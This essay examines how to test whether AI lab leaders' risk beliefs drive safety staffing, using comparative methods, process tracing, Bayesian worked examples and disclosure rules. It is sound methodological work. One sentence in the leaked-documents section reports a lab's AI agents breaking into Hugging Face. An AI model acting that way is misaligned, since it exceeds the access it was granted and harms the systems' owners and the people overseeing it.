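OpenAI and Anthropic seem a promising pair to compare because they do similar work in the same city, compete for the same customers and have employed many of the same people. If they differed only in how worried their leaders are about AI risk, we could attribute any difference in safety staffing to that worry. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this reasoning the method of difference.

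Kurzman (2025) notes in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* that many social scientists credit Mill with endorsing such comparisons for social research, when he had explicitly rejected them. Lijphart thought Mill's standard was too strict, but that researchers should get as close to it as they can.

The comparison also needs more than a good match. Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists four assumptions behind it, and labs seem to break all of them:

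- The cause always produces its effect, and doesn't just make it more likely. But a worried leader may fail to find anyone suitable to hire.
- There are no errors of measurement. But estimates of OpenAI's safety staff range from 30 to about 200.
- The effect has only one cause. But funders, recruits and regulators could all add safety staff.
- Causes don't change one another's effects. But a leader's worry probably adds more staff at a lab with money to spend than at a poor one.

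Seawright's *Beyond Mill* sets out a requirement for paired comparisons that applies directly to labs. OpenAI can show us what safety staffing Anthropic would have had under a less worried leader only if both labs would have had exactly the same staffing under such a leader. There is little reason to believe this, because Anthropic was started by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety.

A rough match between two labs is good enough only if their other differences have small effects, and whether they do is most of what we are trying to find out. Someone who thinks the founding team matters as much as the chief executive will not accept that differences between founding teams have small effects. Seawright makes the same point with David Koch and John Menard, two conservative American billionaires who share many political views. Even if they were identical twins, they would have different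 friends and experiences, any of which might explain why one is more open about his politics.

He still thinks comparisons are worth making, because they sharpen definitions and suggest when a cause might have more effect. Comparing xAI with OpenAI showed that the result depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work. It also suggests that a leader's views may matter more at a company where nobody else has much power, which could be tested at other labs.

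A small set of cases also makes each exception look more important than it is. Musk warned about AI and had a tiny safety team at xAI, which is a fifth of the evidence in a comparison of five labs. That exception refutes the direct path only if the claim is that worried leaders always build large safety teams, and it only slightly weakens the claim that they usually do. Lijphart warned against giving single exceptions too much weight and admitted to having done it himself, when he cited the Netherlands between the wars, which had six parties and was stable, against a theory that many political parties make a country unstable.

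### Why labs are worse than a random sample

The margins of error above are valid only if the labs are independent of each other, chosen at random and measured well, and none of this is true of frontier labs.

The labs share founders, employees and investors, so they aren't independent cases. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Elon Musk helped found both OpenAI and xAI, and Jaan Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropologists call a similar difficulty Galton's problem. If one society copied two customs from its neighbour, the two societies shouldn't count as independent evidence that the customs go together. Likewise, if the people who left OpenAI brought both their worry about risk and their plans for safety research, finding the two together at Anthropic partly repeats the evidence from OpenAI.

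This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because six related labs tell us less than six unrelated ones. The labs also hire from the same pool of researchers, so comparing them overstates how much a popular leader adds to the field when researchers move from one lab to another. Copying can also hide a link between leaders' beliefs and safety staffing. When rival leaders sign the same statement about extinction, their stated concern becomes more alike, even if their beliefs and safety teams remain far apart.

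We also see only the companies that reached the frontier. Suppose there are 40 start-ups, ten with each combination of worried or unworried leader and large or small safety team, so worry and staffing are unrelated. Suppose also that a worried leader attracts investors, a large safety team attracts researchers, and a start-up needs at least one of these to survive. The ten with neither fail. Among the survivors, half of the 20 worried leaders have large safety teams, compared with all ten unworried leaders. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that worry reduces safety staffing.

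Survival could also create the opposite error. If staff leave labs whose leaders talk about danger but don't fund safety work, and investors leave labs that fund safety work but never mention danger, the remaining labs will be those where talk and staffing match. We don't know which kind of selection is stronger. The people most worried about AI may also refuse to build it. MIRI, for example, never became a frontier lab. Leaving out organisations like it removes the most worried leaders from the comparison, which tends to make any real link look weaker.

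Bad measurement usually weakens a link too. If the errors in both measures are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of B × reliability of S)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between labs. If half of the variation in each measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as about 0.3. At that strength, we would need more than 40 labs to pass the usual test.

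Some errors can instead make leaders' beliefs and safety staffing look more closely linked than they are. A company that wants a reputation for safety may publicise its leader's warnings and also give more employees a safety title. Stated concern and the number of staff counted as working on safety would then rise together, even if the leader's beliefs and the employees' work hadn't changed.

Measurement error causes a less obvious problem when we try to rule out a common cause. Take the common-cause row of the first table, where the founders' worry produces the whole correlation and the leader's belief has no effect. If we measured the founders' worry perfectly and included it in a regression, the estimated effect of the leader would be zero, as it should be. If half of the variation in our measure of the founders' worry is noise, the regression removes only part of their influence and credits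 the rest to the leader. The estimated effect of the leader's belief is then

(0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.43

even with an unlimited number of labs. Old interviews and forum posts are a poor guide to what a founding team believed, so we should expect this error in any real attempt. It would favour the direct path.

### Does adding years multiply the evidence?

Observing six labs every year for ten years gives 60 data points, and observing them every month gives 720. These repeated observations add little information about labs in general, because most of what makes Anthropic different from Meta this year also made it different last year. Similarly, measuring the same six adults every year for ten years would tell us little about other people's heights.

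A standard formula for averages shows how little the repeats may add. If ρ is the correlation between any two years at the same lab, T years at each of n labs are worth about

nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With six labs, ten years and ρ = 0.9, the 60 rows are worth about 6.6. Monthly figures with the same correlation between months would raise this only to 6.7. If ρ were 0.5, the 60 annual rows would be worth about 11, which is better but still not 60.

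Observing a lab over several years is more useful when its leader's views change, because we can then compare the lab with its own past. Lijphart thought that comparing one country at two times usually controls for more than comparing two countries. His example was a study of parties and interest groups in Germany under the Weimar Republic and the postwar government in Bonn. He warned that a country is never quite the same at two times, and this is even more true of labs that grow as fast as Anthropic has.

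The method also needs leaders' stated views to change over time. Amodei has been worried for as long as Anthropic has existed, so its history can't show what happens there when the leader starts to worry. Zuckerberg has never voiced much concern, so Meta's history can't show this either. Altman's message did change between 2023 and 2025, but a result that seemed to rest on 60 rows would then rest largely on OpenAI. Political scientists had a similar difficulty with election laws, which also change slowly. *Response to MacKinnon and Webb* agrees with its critics that causal estimates can be very unreliable with few clusters (groups of related observations, such as all the years from one lab), especially when treatment is very uneven across them.

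Researchers with far more data also have reasons to study a few cases closely. In research on whether democracies avoid war with one another, statistical work came first and detailed case studies then complemented it, according to an article in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998). Scholars use such studies to check that they have measured the right thing and to refine their claims about causes. Collier counts better causal analysis within single cases among the main advances since Lijphart wrote.

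If the explanations predict different things about a single lab, we can test them without adding more labs, because one lab can provide many observations. Suppose a lab hires 40 more safety staff in a year. If the leader's fear of extinction caused the hiring, we would expect many of the new staff to work on controlling future models. If a new law caused it, more of them should test current models and write reports for regulators. If employees caused it, managers might have approved jobs that the existing safety team had already requested.

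These observations aren't independent either, because the same chief executive approved all the jobs. What we learned about one lab also might not hold at another. But we could use them to find out why that lab hired 40 people, which we can't do with a correlation across six labs.

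## What evidence from inside a lab could separate them?

When a lab hires 40 safety researchers, the people who requested, approved and funded the jobs usually leave emails, budgets and minutes. Process tracing uses such records to test rival explanations of a single case. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which here means evidence we would expect to find more often under one explanation than under another. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) recommends using evidence from within a case to guard against the errors that come from only comparing cases. A comparison of five labs is prone to those errors.

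Collier advises describing a situation carefully at several moments before trying to explain what changed between them. For a lab, that means knowing how many safety staff it had, and in which jobs, before and after each decision. Outsiders don't have such a series of staffing figures for any of the five labs.

### Four tests

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of an explanation. Collier sorts them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

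A straw-in-the-wind test can neither confirm an explanation nor rule it out. Suppose a chief executive emails the staff an essay about extinction a month before the lab doubles its safety team. This would be more likely if the chief executive's fear led to the hiring, so it slightly favours the direct path from belief to staffing. But a chief executive who was repeating what the co-founders or the safety team had been saying could have sent the same email.

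A hoop test can rule out an explanation but can't confirm it. For example, if a funder caused a lab to create safety jobs, the funder must have been in touch with the lab before it planned them. Most investors talk to a company early, so early contact is only weak evidence that a funder caused the jobs. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant fails this test as the origin of OpenAI's safety team because the team already existed.

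Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, confirms an explanation, but failing it doesn't rule the explanation out. A term sheet that released a funder's money only after the lab had hired 15 safety researchers would be smoking-gun evidence that the funder shaped staffing, especially if the lab had raised its hiring plan from five to 15 that week. The lack of such a term sheet wouldn't rule out the funder's influence, because the funder could have made the same demand in conversation.

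A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Collier reports that such tests are rare in social science, but that several weaker tests can sometimes achieve the same result together. Suppose a lab's managers request ten safety jobs and the other founders are content with ten. The chief executive changes the number to 40 and writes in the margin that ten people won't prevent a catastrophe. If no funder had raised the subject, no employee had threatened to quit and nothing had happened outside the lab, the direct path from belief to staffing would be almost the only explanation left.

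The same document can be strong or weak evidence, depending on what else we know. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dead racehorse trainer had been carrying a surgical knife. If nobody would carry such a knife except to injure a horse, it is a smoking gun. If it is merely an odd thing to carry, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, a chief executive's signature on a hiring approval is strong evidence if they sign only for jobs they personally want, but very weak evidence if they sign for every hire.

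Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, treat such evidence as probabilistic and combine it with correlations across cases. Their *Supplementary Materials* restate a perfect hoop test as a clue that is certain to appear if the explanation is true, and a perfect smoking gun as a clue that never appears if the explanation is false. Real clues are seldom perfect, so how much we learn from one also depends on how confident we were in the explanation beforehand.

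For example, suppose a search would find an email about extinction 90% of the time if a leader's fear had caused the hiring, and 50% of the time if it hadn't. If the search finds none, someone who had been 50% confident that fear caused the hiring should now be about 17% confident, but someone who had been 95% confident should still be at 79%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two careful people could read the same archive and still disagree.

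### What each explanation predicts

To apply the tests, we need to decide what each explanation would lead us to find in a lab's files.

| Record | Direct path | Founders | Funders | Employees | Shared event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Chief executive gives safety more than managers requested | Safety gets a large share from the first budget | Safety spending rises after a funder asks for it | Increases match what the safety team requested | Increases at several labs within months |
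| Hiring approvals | Chief executive approves jobs that others wanted to cut | Any founder approves them, often for former colleagues | Approvals mention a funder's conditions | Approvals follow repeated requests or threats to quit | Approvals mention a new model, incident or law |
| Board minutes | Chief executive argues for safety jobs against doubters | Little debate, because the founders already agree | Funder's director asks about safety headcount | Managers warn that staff may leave | Directors discuss the event, then staffing |
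| Term sheets | No staffing condition, or one the chief executive added | Founders refuse terms that would limit safety work | Money depends on safety hiring | No staffing condition | New clauses about legal or safety risks |
| Emails | Chief executive sets a number and gives fear of catastrophe as the reason | Founders agree on a safety team before they choose a chief executive | Chief executive asks what would satisfy the funder | Chief executive asks how many people might quit | Managers mention rivals, regulators or headlines |
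| Exit interviews | Safety staff say the chief executive lost interest | Safety staff follow a founder who is leaving | Safety staff blame a change of investors | Safety staff say managers stopped listening to them | Safety staff say attention faded after the event |
| Order of dates | Leader's worry, then jobs | Founders' plan, then chief executive and money | Funder's request, then a larger plan | Staff request, then approval | Event, then jobs at most labs |

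Even with all these records, the founders' influence is hard to separate from the direct path, because the leader is usually a founder. For example, an email from Dario Amodei in January 2021 about hiring safety researchers would fit both explanations. The most useful records would come from disagreements between the chief executive and the other founders over how many safety staff to have. If they always agreed, we couldn't tell from their approvals whose views mattered.

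Disagreements also help us judge the influence of funders and employees. If a funder asks for a safety team that the founders were already building, the minutes will show a request followed by hiring, just as they would if the funder had caused the hiring. We would learn more from a request that the founders resisted at first.

Collier describes another kind of clue, an auxiliary outcome, which is a side effect we would expect to find if a proposed cause was at work. In "Silver Blaze", the trainer lamed some sheep while practising to injure the horse. The sheep had nothing to do with his death, but they make Holmes's account of it more believable. For labs, even without documents from Anthropic, we could look at a funder's other investments. Jaan Tallinn has invested in more than 100 start-ups. If he asked many of them to hire safety staff and they did, it becomes more likely that he asked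 Anthropic too. If he never asked any of them, his influence on Anthropic's hiring looks less likely.

### An example with invented numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think the four named tests are unnecessary. In their view evidence favours one explanation over another by some degree, and we should estimate that degree directly. They use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation H after we have seen evidence E:

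P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is how probable we thought the explanation was before seeing the evidence. P(E | H), called the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. P(E) is how probable the evidence was, averaged across all the explanations.

Suppose the main reason for a lab's safety staffing could be the direct path from the leader's beliefs, the founders or the funders. We have no reason to favour any of them, so each starts at one third (all the numbers in this example are invented). We then learn that safety staffing held up after the stakes of the lab's risk-concerned funders shrank to almost nothing. If the leader or the founders were the main reason, this was quite likely, since they are all still there, so we give it a likelihood of 0.7 in both cases. If the funders were the main reason, we would have expected a decline, so we give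 it 0.2 rather than zero, because a reputation the funders helped to build could keep attracting recruits after they had gone.

| Main reason | Before | Likelihood | Before × likelihood | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.44 |
| Founders | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.44 |
| Funders | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.533, which is P(E), and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The funder hypothesis is now less probable, but the direct-path and founder hypotheses are still equally probable. The evidence was equally likely under both, so more evidence of the same kind would never separate them.

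A different document might separate the explanations. Suppose we find an email in which the chief executive raises the safety hiring plan above what the other founders wanted. We judge the likelihood of such an email to be 0.6 under the direct path, 0.2 if the founders shape both beliefs and staffing, and 0.3 if the funders do. The probabilities of the three explanations then become about 0.68, 0.23 and 0.10. Fairfield and Charman stress that we have to judge these new likelihoods with the earlier evidence in mind, because two clues from the same source shouldn't count twice.

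The calculation requires explanations that exclude each other. A leader and a funder can both have an effect, so the example is about the main reason. For real cases, Fairfield and Charman would split the possibilities more finely, into "mostly the leader", "both about equally" and so on, and would start again if a new explanation came up. If we add employees as a fourth explanation, start each at 0.25 and give employees a likelihood of 0.7 as well, the funders end at 0.09 and the other three at 0.30 each.

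How strong is the evidence against the funders? Fairfield and Charman measure strength in decibels, as for sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂))

This evidence favors the direct path over the funders explanation by 10 × log₁₀(0.7 / 0.2), or about 5.4 decibels. One suggested threshold for decisive evidence is roughly 30 decibels, which means the evidence is a thousand times more likely under one explanation than the other. Reaching that threshold would take six separate clues of this strength. Someone who began by giving the funders explanation 60% and the other two explanations 20% each would still give the funders explanation 30% after seeing this clue.

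The likelihoods are also guesses. If we thought that staffing caused by funders had an even chance of holding up without them, perhaps because the reputation was so strong, the probability that funders were the cause would fall only from 0.33 to 0.26. Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is partly arbitrary. They see the main benefit as showing exactly where two people disagree. Other scholars have doubted that the method is worth the trouble, and *Understanding Bayesianism* is a reply to them.

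Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its safety staffing "held", and the answer depends on the measure, because the number of safety staff may have grown tenfold while their share of all staff fell. The share was likely to fall at any company growing so fast, whoever was responsible for its safety team. With likelihoods of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 for a falling share, the probability of the funder explanation rises only from 0.33 to 0.36. If we instead counted the fall as a failure to hold and used the complements of the earlier likelihoods (0.3, 0.3 and 0.8), it would rise to 0.57, wrongly making the funder explanation the most likely.

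### Anthropic's first safety team

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. The public evidence gives each explanation a different result:

- Employees fail a hoop test. The founders were choosing staff before the company existed, so there was nobody yet to put pressure on them.
- ChatGPT fails on dates, because OpenAI released it more than a year after Anthropic had announced its first funding. GPT-3 came early enough, but it was available to everyone at OpenAI, and most people there didn't leave to start a safety-minded lab.
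- Funders come close to failing as the source of the plan. Amodei wrote his memo about a lab that would be 75% "public good" while he still worked at OpenAI, months before Anthropic announced any investors. Funders could still have changed how many people the founders hired.
- Founders pass a hoop test, since at least two of them had been publishing on AI safety since 2016.
- The direct path passes the same test on the same evidence, because one of those two was Amodei.

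No public evidence conclusively supports any of these explanations. The most useful documents would be the founders' hiring plans from early 2021 and any that show who proposed the number of safety jobs.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced Superalignment about seven months after it released ChatGPT, so the timing fits the shared-event explanation. It also fits the direct path, because Sam Altman had been writing about the danger since 2015. But if his worry had been the main reason for the team, we would expect him to have defended it when computing power was short. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for computing power. This is more than weak evidence against the direct path, but it doesn't rule it out, because a worried leader might refuse computing power to a team whose research plan he had come to doubt. The evidence also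 concerns computing power rather than staffing.

The team's shortage of computing power reportedly got worse after Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work, although one source said it had existed from the start. This is weak evidence for the influence of founders or employees, and it is hard to say which, since he was both a co-founder and an employee of OpenAI.

Nothing public shows who first proposed the team, how many new jobs OpenAI approved for it or whether any investor asked about it. If Sutskever and Jan Leike first proposed it in 2022, before ChatGPT, the shared event would explain only why OpenAI approved the team. If Altman first proposed it in the spring of 2023, the direct path would seem much more likely than it does now.

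### Can we trust what comes out?

Outsiders see only the documents somebody chose to release. The emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are mostly about money and control, because the lawyers were arguing over those. They contain little about hiring safety researchers, but people at OpenAI may still have written about it. Leaks are also selective. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times saw company emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing of models months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone who leaks emails about a rushed test may have no reason to include any in which the same executives approved more testers.

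A researcher could reduce selection bias by asking for every hiring approval from a given period, not just the interesting ones. Court cases also help, because the two sides want different documents in the record and each can object to the other's selection. The 2015 emails are especially useful because the people who wrote them were writing to each other and probably weren't thinking about a jury a decade later. Executives at AI labs now know their emails could be used in court, so emails from 2026 may be less candid.

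Leaders also have reason to flatter themselves. A chief executive may recall insisting on a large safety team when the co-founders did most of the insisting. Fairfield and Charman deal with this by treating an interview as evidence that the chief executive made the claim, not that the claim is true. We then ask how likely the chief executive was to make it under each explanation.

Suppose a chief executive would claim the credit 90% of the time if they deserved it and 60% of the time if the co-founders did. The claim is then only 1.5 times likelier under the direct path, which makes it very weak evidence, at less than two decibels. Now suppose a co-founder who is suing the chief executive gives the same account, and would do so 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. That account is ten times likelier under the direct path, or ten decibels. These figures are invented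 too. Testimony from hostile witnesses is valuable when they concede something, but much less so when they say what we would expect from an enemy, as some of xAI's former employees may have done.

Several witnesses who agree can also provide less evidence than they seem to. Six people from one team who heard the same complaint at the same meeting are closer to one source than to six.

The hardest objection to answer is that anyone who knows the outcome can make the documents fit it. If Anthropic's safety team had stayed small, we could have used emails about money to explain that too. The usual remedy is to write down the predictions, and preferably the likelihoods, before opening the files. Fairfield and Charman point out that the order in which we consider evidence shouldn't change the final probabilities, so by their logic a late prediction is as good as an early one. The mathematics is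 right, but people find it difficult to say honestly how surprised they would have been by something they have already read. It is too late to predict the outcomes of well-known episodes, but we can still make predictions about documents that nobody outside the lab has seen, such as Anthropic's hiring plans from 2021.

### Losing a funder overnight

An accident can sometimes partly substitute for an experiment. If a funder concerned about AI risk suddenly went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI, and the lab's safety hiring then fell, we could be fairly sure that the safety hiring hadn't caused the bankruptcy.

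FTX's collapse in November 2022 looks like such an accident, but it removed little influence over Anthropic, because FTX's shares carried no votes and Anthropic already had the money. OpenAI also released ChatGPT that month, so even with perfect monthly headcounts, we couldn't tell whether a change in Anthropic's safety hiring that winter came from losing FTX or from the sudden mass market for chatbots.

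Musk's break with OpenAI in 2017–18 is a weaker test. He stopped giving money the lab was counting on, but he left after a quarrel over who should control the lab, and the quarrel itself could have affected safety staffing.

A better case would be a lab that still depended on the funder for money and gave the funder a say in its decisions. We would also have to separate the effects of the two, since a lab that loses a quarter of its income will cut safety jobs even if the funder never mentioned them. One way is to compare the cuts to safety staff with the cuts to other staff. If the lab cut safety staff by half, from 20 to 10, and other staff by a tenth, from 80 to 72, that suggests the funder had been protecting the safety jobs. If it cut both by a fifth, the lost income is enough to explain the cuts.

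### An experiment on job applicants

An experiment can easily randomize what job applicants read about a chief executive's beliefs, though not the beliefs themselves. Safety researchers could read invented job advertisements from an unnamed lab and say which jobs they would apply for. Some advertisements would quote the chief executive warning of catastrophe, and others would quote a bland remark about innovation. Pay, location and team size would also vary at random. The lab has to be unnamed because people's existing opinions of a real lab, such as Anthropic, would affect their answers.

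Colonnelli and colleagues designed their experiment on Brazilian job-seekers in much this way. A version for AI labs could usefully add a guarantee of computing power to half the advertisements, independently of the quotation. Leike left OpenAI complaining that its actions didn't match its words, and adding the guarantee would show how much a leader's warning affects applications without a commitment of resources. If the warning raised applications only when the guarantee came with it, a leader's speeches alone would be a poor explanation for a large safety team.

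There may not be enough safety researchers for the simplest version. Suppose 40% would apply without the warning and 50% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

Two groups would require almost 770 people, but McAleese counted only about 600 technical AI safety staff worldwide in 2025. The experimenters could ask each person about 20 advertisements, as in Brazil, or include students and engineers who might move into the field. Including newcomers could also show whether a leader's warnings bring people into safety work or only move them between labs.

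People who say they would apply for an invented job don't have to follow through, so a lab could run a more realistic test with its own recruiting emails. It would send half of the candidates an email that quotes the chief executive's real warnings and the other half one that doesn't, then count the applications from each group. The lab might not publish the result if it was embarrassing.

These experiments would test only whether a leader's words attract recruits, not whether a worried leader approves more jobs, which is the central step in the direct path.

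### Could disclosure rules supply the numbers?

Reliable staffing figures would improve all these designs. Several rules from 2025 and 2026 require labs to disclose safety information or set up safety teams, but their published summaries don't list a safety headcount among the main requirements.

California's law requires labs to publish frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Labs could choose to include staffing figures in them. An auditor might have checked those figures, but Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that the final law left out the third-party audits in earlier proposals.

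The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give the people who manage risk enough human, financial and computing resources, according to ASIS International. It is hard to check whether a company has provided enough people without asking how many there are. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules, including by requesting information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But companies can comply with the law without following the code, and what they tell the Commission may not become public.

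The companies behind all five labs signed the White House accord of September 2026, which deals directly with teams. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

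None of the listed commitments specifies the team's size. A lab could presumably comply by assigning three people or renaming an existing group. The team's job is also closer to internal auditing than to research on controlling future models, so a lab could form a large team without adding any alignment researchers. The commitments are voluntary, and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

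The accord could still be informative, because it sets the same requirements for leaders who have said very different things about risk. If stated concern has much effect on staffing, Amodei's lab should go well beyond the minimum, while Mark Zuckerberg's does roughly what it promised. Testing this would require headcounts from before and after September 2026, since otherwise the accord would be one more shared event that raised staffing everywhere at once. Payroll records would contain those headcounts, and the auditors and board committees may well see them, but nobody has promised to publish them.

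A rule requiring labs to publish safety headcounts would give them a reason to relabel jobs, for example by calling product testers safety researchers. An auditor could limit this by counting the same list of jobs at every lab, starting several years back, before anyone knew the counts would be published.

Even better evidence would include the number of safety jobs that managers requested, the number the chief executive approved and the number the lab filled. Two labs might each hire 12 safety researchers in a year. At one, managers requested 40 jobs and the chief executive approved 15. At the other, managers requested 15 and the chief executive approved them all. Hiring figures alone would make the labs look identical, although one leader turned down 25 safety jobs and the other turned down none. Even the fuller figures would miss jobs that managers never requested because they expected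 a refusal.
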